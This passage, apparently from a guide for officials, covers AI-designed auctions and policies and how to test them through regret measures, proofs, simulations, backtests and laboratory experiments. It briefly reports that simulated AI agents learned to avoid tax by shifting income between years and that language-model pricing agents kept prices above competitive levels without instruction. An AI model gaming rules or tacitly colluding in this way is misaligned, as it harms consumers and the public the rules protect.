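The rival method was RegretNet, a neural network that Dütting and colleagues trained to act as an auction. One part turns bids into each bidder's chance of getting each item, and another sets the payments. The network's structure ensures that nobody pays more than they bid for what they get, but it does not ensure that bidding honestly is each bidder's best strategy. Training has to push the network towards this, which requires a measure of how far it falls short.

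The measure is regret, the most that a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Suppose two bidders value a piano at 10 and 6, and both bid honestly. In a first-price auction the winner pays 10 and gains nothing. She could have bid just over 6 and gained almost 4, so her regret is nearly 4. In a second-price auction she pays 6 and gains 4 already, and no other bid would do better, so her regret is zero. RegretNet's training uses the expected value

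$$\text{rgt}_i = E\Big[\max_{v'_i}\, u_i(v_i;\, v'_i, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i;\, v_i, v_{-i})\Big]$$

where *v*ᵢ is what the items are truly worth to bidder *i*, *v*′ᵢ is what she reports instead, *v*₋ᵢ is everyone else's bids and *u*ᵢ is her gain. The auction is strategy-proof only if this number is exactly zero for every bidder.

Dütting and colleagues trained their networks on 640,000 simulated sets of values, rewarding revenue and penalising regret. Where theorists already knew the best auction, the networks came close to it, with average regret below 0.001. The networks also produced auctions for problems that nobody had solved, with up to five bidders and ten items.

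An average regret below 0.001 is much weaker than a proof that an auction is strategy-proof. In one test the network earned revenue of 0.554, although the best possible strategy-proof auction earns 0.550. Dütting and colleagues explain that the remaining regret makes this possible. A tiny departure from strategy-proofness produced a larger gain in revenue, so an official should be suspicious when a learned auction slightly outperforms one proved to be strategy-proof.

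The average also doesn't show how regret is distributed. In the first-price example the losing bidder has no regret, so the average for the two bidders is only about 2. If values run up to £1 million, an average regret of 0.001 could mean that every bidder can gain £1,000 by lying, or that one in a thousand can gain almost £1 million. Bidders have a strong incentive to look for cases where lying gains them that much. Conitzer and Sandholm warned in 2002 that once an expert has written a program for misreporting, anyone can copy it.

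Measured regret can also be too low. Dütting and colleagues tested 10,000 sets of values and searched for each bidder's best lie from 1,000 random starting points. Such a search can miss a profitable lie but cannot find one that doesn't exist, so the measured figure is never higher than the true one, as *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Dütting and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the average regret on the samples is close to the average over the whole population, but their theorem assumes that real bidders' values follow the same distribution as the simulated ones.

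Researchers can structure the network so that bidders cannot gain by lying, or they can try to verify the network after training. Kong and colleagues report that the first approach often reduces revenue and the second is hard to scale. They split a trained network's internal activity into 512 features, then turned features up and down to see whether revenue or a bidder's gain changed as they predicted. This can help explain why an auction rewards lying, but it doesn't set an upper limit on regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying.

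Another approach is to treat the network's answer as a conjecture. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) used the method of Dütting and colleagues on small cases with a buyer who wants only one item. The economists saw a pattern in the network's answers, extended it to any number of items and proved that the resulting mechanism was optimal. They thought it would have been nearly infeasible to find this mechanism from first principles alone. Anyone who uses it can rely on the proof instead of the network.

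Researchers at Alibaba reported in 2021 that a neural auction was placing advertisements on the company's shopping site Taobao. They had structured it so that a higher bid never lowers an advertiser's rank. According to Kong and colleagues, the opacity of neural auctions still hinders their adoption where the stakes are high.

### Mechanisms as readable code

A language model can write a mechanism as a short program that people can read. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) describes a method in which a search tool keeps the highest-scoring programs and prompts the language model to combine or alter them, often for hundreds of rounds.

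These mechanisms are strategy-proof because a separate piece of code, written by the researchers rather than the language model, repairs every candidate before the tool scores it. In an auction of one item, the repair finds the lowest price above which any bid from the winner would still win, and charges her that price. If she bid less than that, nobody gets the item. The price depends only on the other bids, so she cannot gain by misreporting. An auditor can therefore concentrate on the repair code, which is about fifteen lines long, whatever the language model wrote. The repair tries prices only in steps of 0.00001, so it could miss odd behaviour between two steps.

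As a test, Liu and colleagues asked for the revenue-maximising auction that the economist Roger Myerson had derived in 1981. Myerson's seller compares bidders by their "virtual value",

$$v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

where *F*(*v*) is the probability that a bidder's value is below *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the density of values at *v*. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, unless every virtual value is negative, in which case the seller keeps it. If values are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, the formula becomes 2*v* − 1,000, so the seller should refuse any bid below £500.

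GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, found the formula after about 200 rounds of trial and error. Stronger models produced it within two rounds and cited Myerson when the researchers asked for an explanation. Liu and colleagues concede that recalling a known formula would help little with an unsolved problem.

Readable programs also improved on a rule designed by people. In this problem, four bidders compete for two identical items under VCG, with no seller to receive the payments. The aim is to return as much money as possible to the bidders while keeping honest bidding their best strategy. The human rule returned 0.494 on average, the best readable program 0.592 and a neural network 0.625, so the readable program returned about 5 per cent less than the network.

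Some AI systems design mechanisms without proving any theorem about them, so the evidence for their designs has to come from tests. The AI Economist and the LLM Economist search for tax schedules in simulation, and Democratic AI used games with people to learn a way of sharing money.

### Limits that computing cannot remove

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to any rule, not only elections, that chooses among three or more outcomes without using chance. If people may rank the outcomes in any order, such a rule must either have a dictator or sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose five friends each vote for a holiday city, with ties going to the first city in the alphabet. Two want Athens, two want Berlin, and one wants Cairo but prefers Berlin to Athens. If everyone votes honestly, Athens wins the tie, so the fifth friend does better by voting for Berlin.

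The theorem covers every possible way of turning reports into outcomes, so an AI system cannot find an exception by searching with more computing power. Conitzer and Sandholm note that a designer can avoid the theorem by assuming something about people's preferences. Suppose three colleagues want the office at 17, 19 and 24 degrees, and each dislikes a temperature more the further it is from their favourite. Choosing the middle request, 19, is strategy-proof. The colleague who wants 24 can change the result only by asking for less than 19, which makes the office colder still. But the rule is no longer guaranteed to be strategy-proof if somebody would accept a cold office or a hot one but hates anything in between. If a developer claims that an AI system has got round the theorem, an official should ask what the mechanism assumes about people's preferences.

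Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar theorem about trade in 1983. A seller privately knows what giving up an item would cost, a buyer privately knows what it is worth to them, and either figure could be higher. No mechanism can then bring about every worthwhile trade while also making honesty an equilibrium, leaving both sides willing to take part and running without a subsidy. The VCG solution, for example, needs a subsidy. It charges the buyer the seller's cost and pays the seller the buyer's value, so neither gains by lying. If the item costs the seller £40 and is worth £100 to the buyer, somebody else has to supply the £60 difference.

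Practical mechanisms therefore give up some trades. In the random-offerer mechanism, a coin toss decides which side names a take-it-or-leave-it price. Suppose the seller's cost is zero and the buyer's value is equally likely to be £10 or £30. If the seller names the price, she asks for £30, because a 50% chance of £30 is worth more on average than a certain £10, and a buyer with a value of £10 refuses. If the buyer names the price, they always trade. The average gain from trade is £17.50 out of a possible £20, so the possible gain is about 1.14 times the achieved gain.

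Economists once thought that this ratio could never exceed 2, but in 2021 researchers found a case with a ratio of about 2.02. In *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for worse cases with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps those that score best. They fixed the buyer's possible values and let the system rewrite the code that generated the seller's possible costs. It found a case with a ratio of 2.0749. Other researchers had already proved that the ratio never exceeds 3.15, so the worst case lies between 2.0749 and 3.15.

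AlphaEvolve found a weakness in an existing mechanism rather than a better mechanism, and anyone can check the weakness by calculating a single case. Cai and colleagues did this in whole-number arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. Officials could use AI systems in the same way to look for flaws in a proposed design. If a system found a flaw, they could check it themselves without having to trust the system, but they would learn much less if it found none.

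Results about how long a computer needs to solve a problem are less permanent, because many rest on unproved assumptions. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so hardness results that relied on it have lost that support. Conitzer and Sandholm's NP-completeness result did not rely on it, and the theorems about voting, trade and scheduling are unaffected because they involve no assumptions about computers. But an official should be wary of any design that is safe only because working out how to cheat would supposedly take too long.

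### What a machine-checked proof settles

In a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI system writes out every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. For the piano sale, the theorem would be that, for every possible set of bids, no bidder gains by misreporting. Nobody then needs to test samples of bids or trust whoever wrote the proof. This matters when AI systems can produce proofs faster than experts can read them.

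A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) argues that a successful check supports the claim that a design meets the stated formal constraints, but not a broad claim about the world. The running program may also differ from the one in the proof, for instance in how it rounds bids or breaks ties.

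VCG illustrates how much the assumptions leave out. Suppose three items, A, B and C, are for sale. One bidder offers 5 for A and B together, a second offers 7 for B and C, and a third offers 3 for C. The first and third win because their bids total 8, and each pays the loss they cause the other bidders, which is 4 for the first and 2 for the third. Now suppose two partners join, one bidding 100 for B and the other 100 for A and C. They win everything. The first partner pays nothing, because removing that bid would not let anyone else win, and the second pays 3. Together they pay 3 for all three items, when the honest winners would have paid 6, and they can do this even if the items are worth only 4 to them. The proof that VCG is strategy-proof remains correct, because it covers only one person lying alone. Bidders may not need to conspire to get a similar result. In simulated markets, pricing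 agents built on language models have kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude.

Most proofs about auctions also assume that bidders care only about what they get and what they pay. Conitzer and Sandholm call the usual version of this assumption "quite unrealistic", partly because it leaves out friends and enemies. The assumption fails, for example, when a phone company bids for a licence in order to keep a rival out of a city.

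Even when honesty is the best strategy, people may not realise it. The economists Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied applicants to Israeli psychology programmes, which used deferred acceptance. Applicants often ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, although they could only lose by doing so. How people play also depends on how the mechanism looks to them. In an ascending auction, the price climbs until one bidder is left, which gives the same result as a second-price auction if everyone plays well. In laboratories, people tend to bid too much in the second-price auction but play the ascending one nearly correctly. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) makes the same comparison with language models.

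A true theorem about a mechanism can leave out something important. New Zealand's spectrum sale was strategy-proof, but one bidder still paid almost nothing. Gurney and Morstatter observe in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) that automated design searches "within a supplied mechanism language and participant model". If the designer left resale or a shortage of bidders out of that model, a better search will not account for it. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) acknowledges that real problems are vastly more complicated than its examples, and recommends using automated design to provide a starting point or to tune a mechanism that people have already analysed.

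### A checklist for reading a guarantee

Suppose a developer offers a city an AI-designed auction for market stalls, and claims that it is provably truthful and raises 8 per cent more than the present auction. The city could ask these questions:

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| When is honesty best? | Always, whatever other traders bid | "On average", or only if the others are honest |
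| Did anyone prove it? | Yes, and a proof checker or an outside expert confirmed it | Low regret on simulated traders |
| What does the proof assume about traders? | Things the market's manager recognises, such as that each trader wants one stall | A distribution of values that nobody has compared with past bids |
| What could a group of traders gain together? | An estimate, with the worst case that an attacker found | "The auction is strategy-proof" |
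| Does the proof cover the program that will run? | Yes, including rounding and ties | It covers a simplified version |
| Where does the extra 8 per cent come from? | Stalls go to traders who value them more | The auction leaves stalls empty to push up prices |
| Which impossibility theorem applies, and what did the design give up? | A named theorem and a named sacrifice | "The AI found a way round it" |

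If the city had good answers to all of these questions, it would not need a trial to find out whether a trader acting alone can gain by misreporting. It would still need to find out how many traders will turn up and whether they will understand the rules well enough to bid honestly.

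## Testing a design in simulation and against past data

The city with the market-stall auction can get a first idea of how traders will behave from a simulation, a program in which artificial traders go through the auction thousands of times. Simulation is cheap, and nobody loses a stall if the design is bad. But the result depends on how closely the artificial traders resemble real ones, and the resemblance matters even more when a computer also uses the simulation to search for the design.

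### Why the winning design looks better than it is

Suppose a computer tries 1,000 tax schedules, none of which is better than the present one. The simulator's estimate of each schedule's effect on welfare has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than 2 points. The schedule with the highest score will appear to raise welfare by about 6.5 per cent, because the search picks out the largest overestimate. If the computer tries a million schedules, the winner will appear to raise welfare by almost 10 per cent, though it will still be no better than the present schedule.

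Most simulators also have systematic errors. If simulated taxpayers never move abroad, a search for the tax schedule that raises the most revenue will tend to choose one that would drive real taxpayers abroad. The search can therefore produce a result as flattering as the one Santiago's planners got, even if nobody changes the assumptions.

A useful safeguard is to score the winning design in a second simulator that a different team built from different data. In the example, the apparent gain would vanish if the second simulator's errors were unrelated to the first's. Two simulators that run on the same language model probably share many errors.

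### The AI Economist

The best-known attempt to design a policy in simulation is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce developed between 2020 and 2022. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small artificial economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the program shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can see the agents' trades but not their skill levels.

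The agents and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error. An agent's reward rises with its income after tax and falls with the work it does. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare. With τ for the tax rates, *a* for the agents' behaviour, *U*ᵢ for agent *i*'s reward and *W* for social welfare, the planner's task is to

$$\text{maximise } W\big(\tau, a^*(\tau)\big), \quad \text{where each } a^*_i(\tau) \text{ maximises } U_i \text{ given } \tau \text{ and the other agents' behaviour}$$

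This is two-level learning, because the planner's problem contains the agents' problem. If the planner changes taxes again before the agents have adapted, it learns from the wrong response. The researchers therefore phased in taxes and exposed the agents to random rates before the planner began to optimise.

One of their measures of welfare was equality times productivity, which is total income. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, so it is close to 0 if one agent has everything and 1 if all have the same. An economy that earns 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores 500, and so does one that earns 625 coins with an equality of 0.8.

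The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For people at a given level of income, the best tax rate *T* on an extra pound satisfies

$$\frac{T}{1-T} = \frac{1-G}{a\,e}$$

Here *e* is the elasticity, the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra pound. *G* is the weight society puts on the welfare of people with higher incomes, and *a* measures how quickly incomes thin out above that level. With *G* = 0.2 and *a* = 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 38 per cent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 15 per cent. In the four-agent economy, a standard regression on the agents' taxes and incomes gave an elasticity of 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with an elasticity of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade between agents. When the tax on high incomes rises, the best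 builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the gatherers earn less even though they do not pay that tax.

The AI planner outperformed the Saez formula even when the researchers used the elasticity that worked best for it. On equality times productivity, the planner scored 12 per cent higher with four agents and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. On a measure that puts more weight on poorer agents, it scored 8 per cent higher with four agents and 2 per cent higher with ten. In a simpler economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions, the planner's tax rates almost matched the formula's, which is good evidence that the learning method works.

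Some agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 50. The planner kept its lead despite this tax avoidance.

All these gains were measured in the simulated economy where the planner trained, and its tax schedules depended on details of that economy. On one map, water separated a resource-rich half from a poor half. When the two most skilled agents lived in the rich half, the planner taxed fairly high incomes less than low ones, and when they lived elsewhere it did the reverse. Zheng and colleagues regard this as a sign of adaptability, but a government would not know which map resembles its own economy. They also argue that the method escapes the Lucas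 critique because the agents adapt to each new tax. But the agents adapt in pursuit of goals the researchers gave them, and real taxpayers may have different goals.

The team tested an AI tax schedule on people in an earlier version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). Online workers, paid about $20 an hour, played in groups of four under four tax systems in random order. The researchers removed trading because they could not build a usable interface for it, and divided the income brackets by three because people earned less than the agents had. In that version's simulations, the AI planner scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. With people, the AI schedule did about as well as the formula on that measure and better on weighted welfare. These results are not directly comparable with the simulations, because the researchers used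 a simpler schedule with people than in the main simulations.

People also blocked one another's way to the wood and stone and trapped rivals in corners, which the artificial agents had not learned to do. Because the planner's simulations had not included blocking, it could not have designed taxes to discourage it. Zheng and colleagues did not endorse their tax schedule for any real economy.

### The LLM Economist

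*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the specially trained networks with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each of up to 100 workers gets a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and an earning power drawn from the real American distribution. The workers choose how many hours a week to work. The planner, also a language model, reads how incomes and welfare responded to earlier tax schedules, then raises or lowers the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. It improves between rounds without retraining because its instructions include the best results so far.

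This design has some advantages over the AI Economist because workers can hold different views about tax, and researchers can read the reasons the planner and workers give. In some runs, the workers elected the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

The paper's abstract reports that the planner's tax schedule produced more welfare than the Saez formula, but its results section shows that it produced less. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare 93 per cent above that under the actual American schedule, while a Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The comparison favoured the Saez schedule, because the researchers found it by starting from the planner's schedule and improving it.

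An official can infer little about American taxpayers from either figure. The simulated workers lose a fixed amount of welfare when they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and a language model set the size of that loss. Some of the instructions told workers that they were working too little, so the researchers partly caused their response. Karten and colleagues also note that workers' skills never change and that traits such as age and occupation were sampled separately, not in the combinations that real people have.

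### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulations like this one assume that a language model can answer as a particular person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

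In the paper's first version, the agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is a ratio and not the share of answers that the agents got right. A later revision with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw shares for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

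| Who or what answered | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |
| Agents with interviews and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Agents with interviews | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agents with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% | 75% |

The 87 per cent is less impressive beside the last row, where giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75 per cent without any knowledge of individuals. Agents given only facts such as age, sex and education did hardly any better.

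The participants also played five economic games for real money. The interviews did not make the agents more accurate in these games. The average error was 0.29 for the agents with the most information and 0.27 for those with only demographic facts, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves. The agents' choices were closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money. This is a serious weakness for testing a tax or an auction, where people also have money at stake.

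Simulated people also tend to be too much alike. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which simulated answers matched broad averages but varied too little and changed with the wording of the instructions. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) asked 3,200 agents about 20 policies in Canada's AI strategy, and 99.5 per cent of the ratings of support fell in the upper half of the scale. The agents disagreed more about whether the policies would work. Das and colleagues do not present the ratings as estimates of public opinion, but a government that used them that way would expect almost no opposition. This lack of variety matters because a few unusual people can defeat a redesign, as Enron's traders helped to do in California, and a simulation made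 up of near-average agents leaves such people out.

Small changes in a language model's instructions can have large effects on a simulation's results. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had a model act as a mayor who decides each week how far to restrict businesses. Adding one paragraph to the model's instructions, about how epidemics spread, cut the year's simulated infections by about a third.

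### Rules inside the simulation

The programmer of a simulation must also decide who meets whom, who acts first and what everyone can see. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much such choices matter. Four artificial buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, with gains of 70, 45 and 5, totalling 120. The agents achieved 88.6 per cent of this total on average when a program collected sealed offers and matched them, but the same agents achieved only 56.4 per cent when they bargained in random pairs.

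Trading rules affect people's results, so it is reasonable that they affected the agents' too. The ranking of the rules also depended on the language model, which is more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81 per cent of the possible gains by bargaining, but only 35 per cent in a continuous double auction, where traders arrive one at a time and accept an offer or post their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33 per cent by bargaining and 81 per cent in the double auction. A government choosing between the two rules would therefore get opposite recommendations depending on which of these models it used.

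A larger simulation had a similar problem. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a model of a lakeside district in Nepal and gave a cash grant to 20 of them at random. Those 20 spent only 3 to 4 per cent of the money over the next two weeks, whereas real households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. An official who tested a stimulus payment in this simulation would conclude that it does little for local shops. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured. The length of the run also mattered, because the ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed after two weeks but had changed considerably after 26.

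A proposer should repeat a simulation with different language models, orders of play and durations, and report any result that reverses. If the preferred design wins under only one combination, its advantage probably comes from how the simulation was set up.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Builders of simulated populations usually check them against surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), for example, reports that its simulation had 12 per cent less error than a statistical model based on demographics, on survey questions held back for testing. This measures how well the simulation matches what people think now, but an official needs to know how a new rule will change people's behaviour.

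A simulator can predict the level of public support well but the effect of a change badly, or the reverse. Suppose a leaflet raises real support for a tax from 50 to 53 per cent. Simulator A predicts 40 per cent without the leaflet and 43 with it, so it is wrong by 10 points both times but exactly right about the leaflet's effect. Simulator B predicts 50 and 59. Its average error is only 3 points, but it makes the leaflet look three times as effective as it is.

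Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this problem in an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions did, but the models' estimates of the effects were wrong by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the regressions' error. When the researchers chose the instructions that gave the most realistic answers, the estimated effects got worse in eight cases out of nine. Actions were the hardest to predict, and simulated people tended to act on their beliefs about climate, while real people's beliefs had little to do with whether they acted. Newer models may do better, since these three were small and fairly old, but realistic answers would still not be evidence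 that the estimated effects were accurate.

### Forecasting experiments directly

Researchers can ask a language model to forecast the treatment effect in an experiment instead of simulating participants one by one. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models forecast the size of each effect without internet access. Vivalt then compared the forecasts with results that had become public only after the models' training data ended.

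The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the published result, which is less than one mark on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 marks. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

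These are strong results, and an official who has no trial should want such a forecast. But the average error, 0.098, was almost twice the median because some forecasts missed by a lot, and a few papers accounted for much of the squared error. Most of the experiments also gave something to some people while nothing changed for everyone else. When a rule changes for everybody, prices, queues and rivals' behaviour change too. In the Braess network, a trial that let ten drivers use the new link would show a large time saving, and even a perfect forecast of that trial would be wrong about the effect of opening the link to 4,000 drivers.

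### How to run a backtest

Officials can also test a model on a rule change that has already happened. The procedure is simple:

1. Freeze the model. Its builders save the code, data and instructions, and choose the measure of error.
2. Hide the outcome. Somebody else picks a past change that resembles the proposal and keeps the results.
3. Forecast. The builders write down a number and a range.
4. Score. The person with the results calculates the error.
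5. Compare it with the error of a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "the same will happen as last time".

The comparison with the baseline gives a skill score,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that is no better than the baseline and negative for one that is worse. For Astra's mean squared error against the average of the other papers, it is 1 − 0.0213/0.0348, or about 0.39.

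The classic success was a real forecast, so nobody had to hide the outcome. In 1972, before the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway opened around San Francisco, the economist Daniel McFadden and colleagues collected data on how 771 commuters travelled to work. They could not ask how often people had used BART, because it did not exist yet. Instead they described every way of travelling by its cost, riding time, walking and waiting, and estimated how much each of these mattered to commuters. BART could then enter the model as a new combination of familiar features. If *V* is the attractiveness of an option, the model gives BART's share of trips as

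$$P(\text{BART}) = \frac{e^{V_{\text{BART}}}}{e^{V_{\text{car}}} + e^{V_{\text{bus}}} + e^{V_{\text{BART}}}}$$

Suppose a commuter's *V* is −1 for the car, −2 for the bus and −3 for BART. Before BART opens, the model predicts that the commuter will make 73 per cent of trips by car and 27 per cent by bus. After it opens, the predicted shares are 66.5 per cent by car, 24.5 per cent by bus and 9 per cent by BART.

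McFadden's model forecast that 6.3 per cent of commuters would use BART. The official forecast was 15 per cent, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent. With the official forecast as the baseline, the model's skill score is about 0.99. McFadden later said the team had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error in its estimates.

The model probably succeeded because the new railway changed people's options without changing how much they minded a minute's wait. Such forecasts are less reliable when a new rule gives people a reason to behave strategically, because their past choices do not show how they will do so. The formula also has the known weakness of assuming that a new option takes riders from every existing option in proportion to that option's share. If half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company paints half its buses blue, the formula gives each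 of the three options a third of the trips, even though hardly any drivers would switch because of the paint.

A recent backtest shows why officials should look beyond the average score. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) used a language model to predict how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements under pandemic restrictions. They fitted the simulation to one year's data and tested it on a later period. Across six kinds of place, its average error was 21 per cent lower than that of a statistical baseline. But the simulation did worse than the baseline on three of the six. Without workplaces, where the baseline had failed badly, the simulation's average error would have been 18 per cent higher than the baseline's. The test used only ten simulated people and ten dates.

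### When the model has already read the outcome

If an official asks a current language model to forecast BART's ridership in 1975, it may answer 6.2 per cent because the figure was in its training data. It would then score very well even if it could not forecast at all. This problem, called leakage, could have affected the test by Koaik and colleagues, because the test period ended before the language model they used was released. Telling a model to ignore that data is not a reliable safeguard, because nobody can check whether it did.

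Vivalt used only results that became public after each model's training data ended, excluding studies whose findings had appeared earlier, for example in a talk. The models could also flag any result they remembered. They flagged none from the papers in the study, but did recognise some from the excluded ones. Vivalt also repeated the analysis without the papers whose results the models had forecast most accurately, since those results were the most likely to have leaked into the training data.

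A government could also test a model against records that have never left the department, such as claims data from last year's change to a benefit form. Changing the names and dates in a famous case is a weaker safeguard against leakage, because the model may still recognise the story. The outcome can also leak through the builders. If they see the score, adjust the model and test it on the same event again, they are fitting it to the outcome they were supposed to predict, so each hidden outcome provides only one clean test.

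The cleanest test is to have the AI system forecast the effects of a change that is about to happen. A ministry could ask for a written forecast for every new rule it introduces this year, including small ones, and score the forecasts as the results come in. By the time it had to judge a large proposal, the ministry would have a record of how well the system had forecast the responses of the ministry's own public.

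### What a passed simulation permits

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months spent working with a university's emergency planners to build a simulation of up to 13,000 people at a graduation ceremony. The planners used it to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and site layout, not to predict what would happen in an emergency. They began to trust it through scenarios they could check against reality, and early versions were useful partly because the planners could point out what was missing.

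A proposer whose design does well in simulation should be allowed to ask for a test with people, usually paid participants or a small pilot, but not to change the rule for everyone. The school lottery's tie-break rule is an exception, because analysts can check it on real lists. If a simulation with traders reveals a loophole that an engineer can confirm on paper, the designer should fix the rule before spending money on a trial.

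The proposer should also report how many designs the search tried, how the winning design did in a second simulator and which behaviour the simulation left out. For the AI Economist, the omitted behaviour would have included blocking, and researchers could have watched for it from the first session with people. Finally, the proposer should write down what the simulation predicts for the next test. If it predicts that 80 per cent of stallholders will bid close to what a stall is worth to them, and only 40 per cent of paid participants do, the city has learned that both the simulator and the auction need fixing.

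## Testing a design with paid participants

To find out whether stallholders will bid as a simulation predicts, the city can pay people to bid in a trial auction. Economists often compare this kind of experiment with a wind tunnel, as Chen, Cramton and colleagues note in *Market Design, Human Behavior, and Management* (2020). Both test a design at low risk, since nobody flies in the model aircraft and a bad bid in the laboratory costs a participant only a few pounds.

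### How a laboratory test works

In a real auction, only the trader knows what a stall is worth to her, so nobody else can tell whether she bid honestly or whether the stall went to the trader who values it most. Experimenters solve this problem by assigning the values themselves, a method the economist Vernon Smith called inducing value. They might tell a participant that a stall is worth £30 to her in this round. If she wins it for £22, they pay her the £8 difference in cash, so she has a real reason to try to win the stall at a low price.

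Because the experimenter knows every value, she can also calculate the best possible outcome. Suppose there are two stalls, and three participants value a stall at £30, £20 and £12. The best allocation is worth £50. If the auction gives the stalls to the first and third participants, the result is worth £42, so

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{value achieved}}{\text{highest possible value}} = \frac{42}{50} = 84\%$$

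Participants usually play many rounds, with new values each time. They need the practice, and they think of some ways to game a rule only after seeing a few results. The experimenter then changes one rule, keeps everything else the same and compares the outcomes.

### Testing the spectrum auctions

Before the first American spectrum auctions in 1994 and 1995, the economist Charles Plott ran tests of this kind at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Plott's *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (1997) says that the tests began while the FCC was still choosing the broad rules, continued while it developed the software, and helped its staff manage the first auctions. On the question of how much bidders should see, Mapping Ignorance's *Economics and the success of the spectrum auctions* reports that participants who knew their rivals were continuing were more likely to keep bidding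 when they should have dropped out, which theory did not explain.

To test the software, Caltech students first bid as if they were phone companies. They then came back only to try to manipulate the auction, and a separate program repeated every calculation the FCC would have to make. Shortly before the first auction, Plott found that the bidding software was flawed. Nadin (2008) reports in *Auctioning off the FCC's Crown Jewels* that Plott gave the FCC a manual backup system he had built with an undergraduate.

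Bidders still surprised the FCC by punishing rivals and sending signals through their bids. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* summarises a review by the experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith, who point out that researchers had seen such behaviour many times in laboratories. The FCC could have learned about it without running new experiments.

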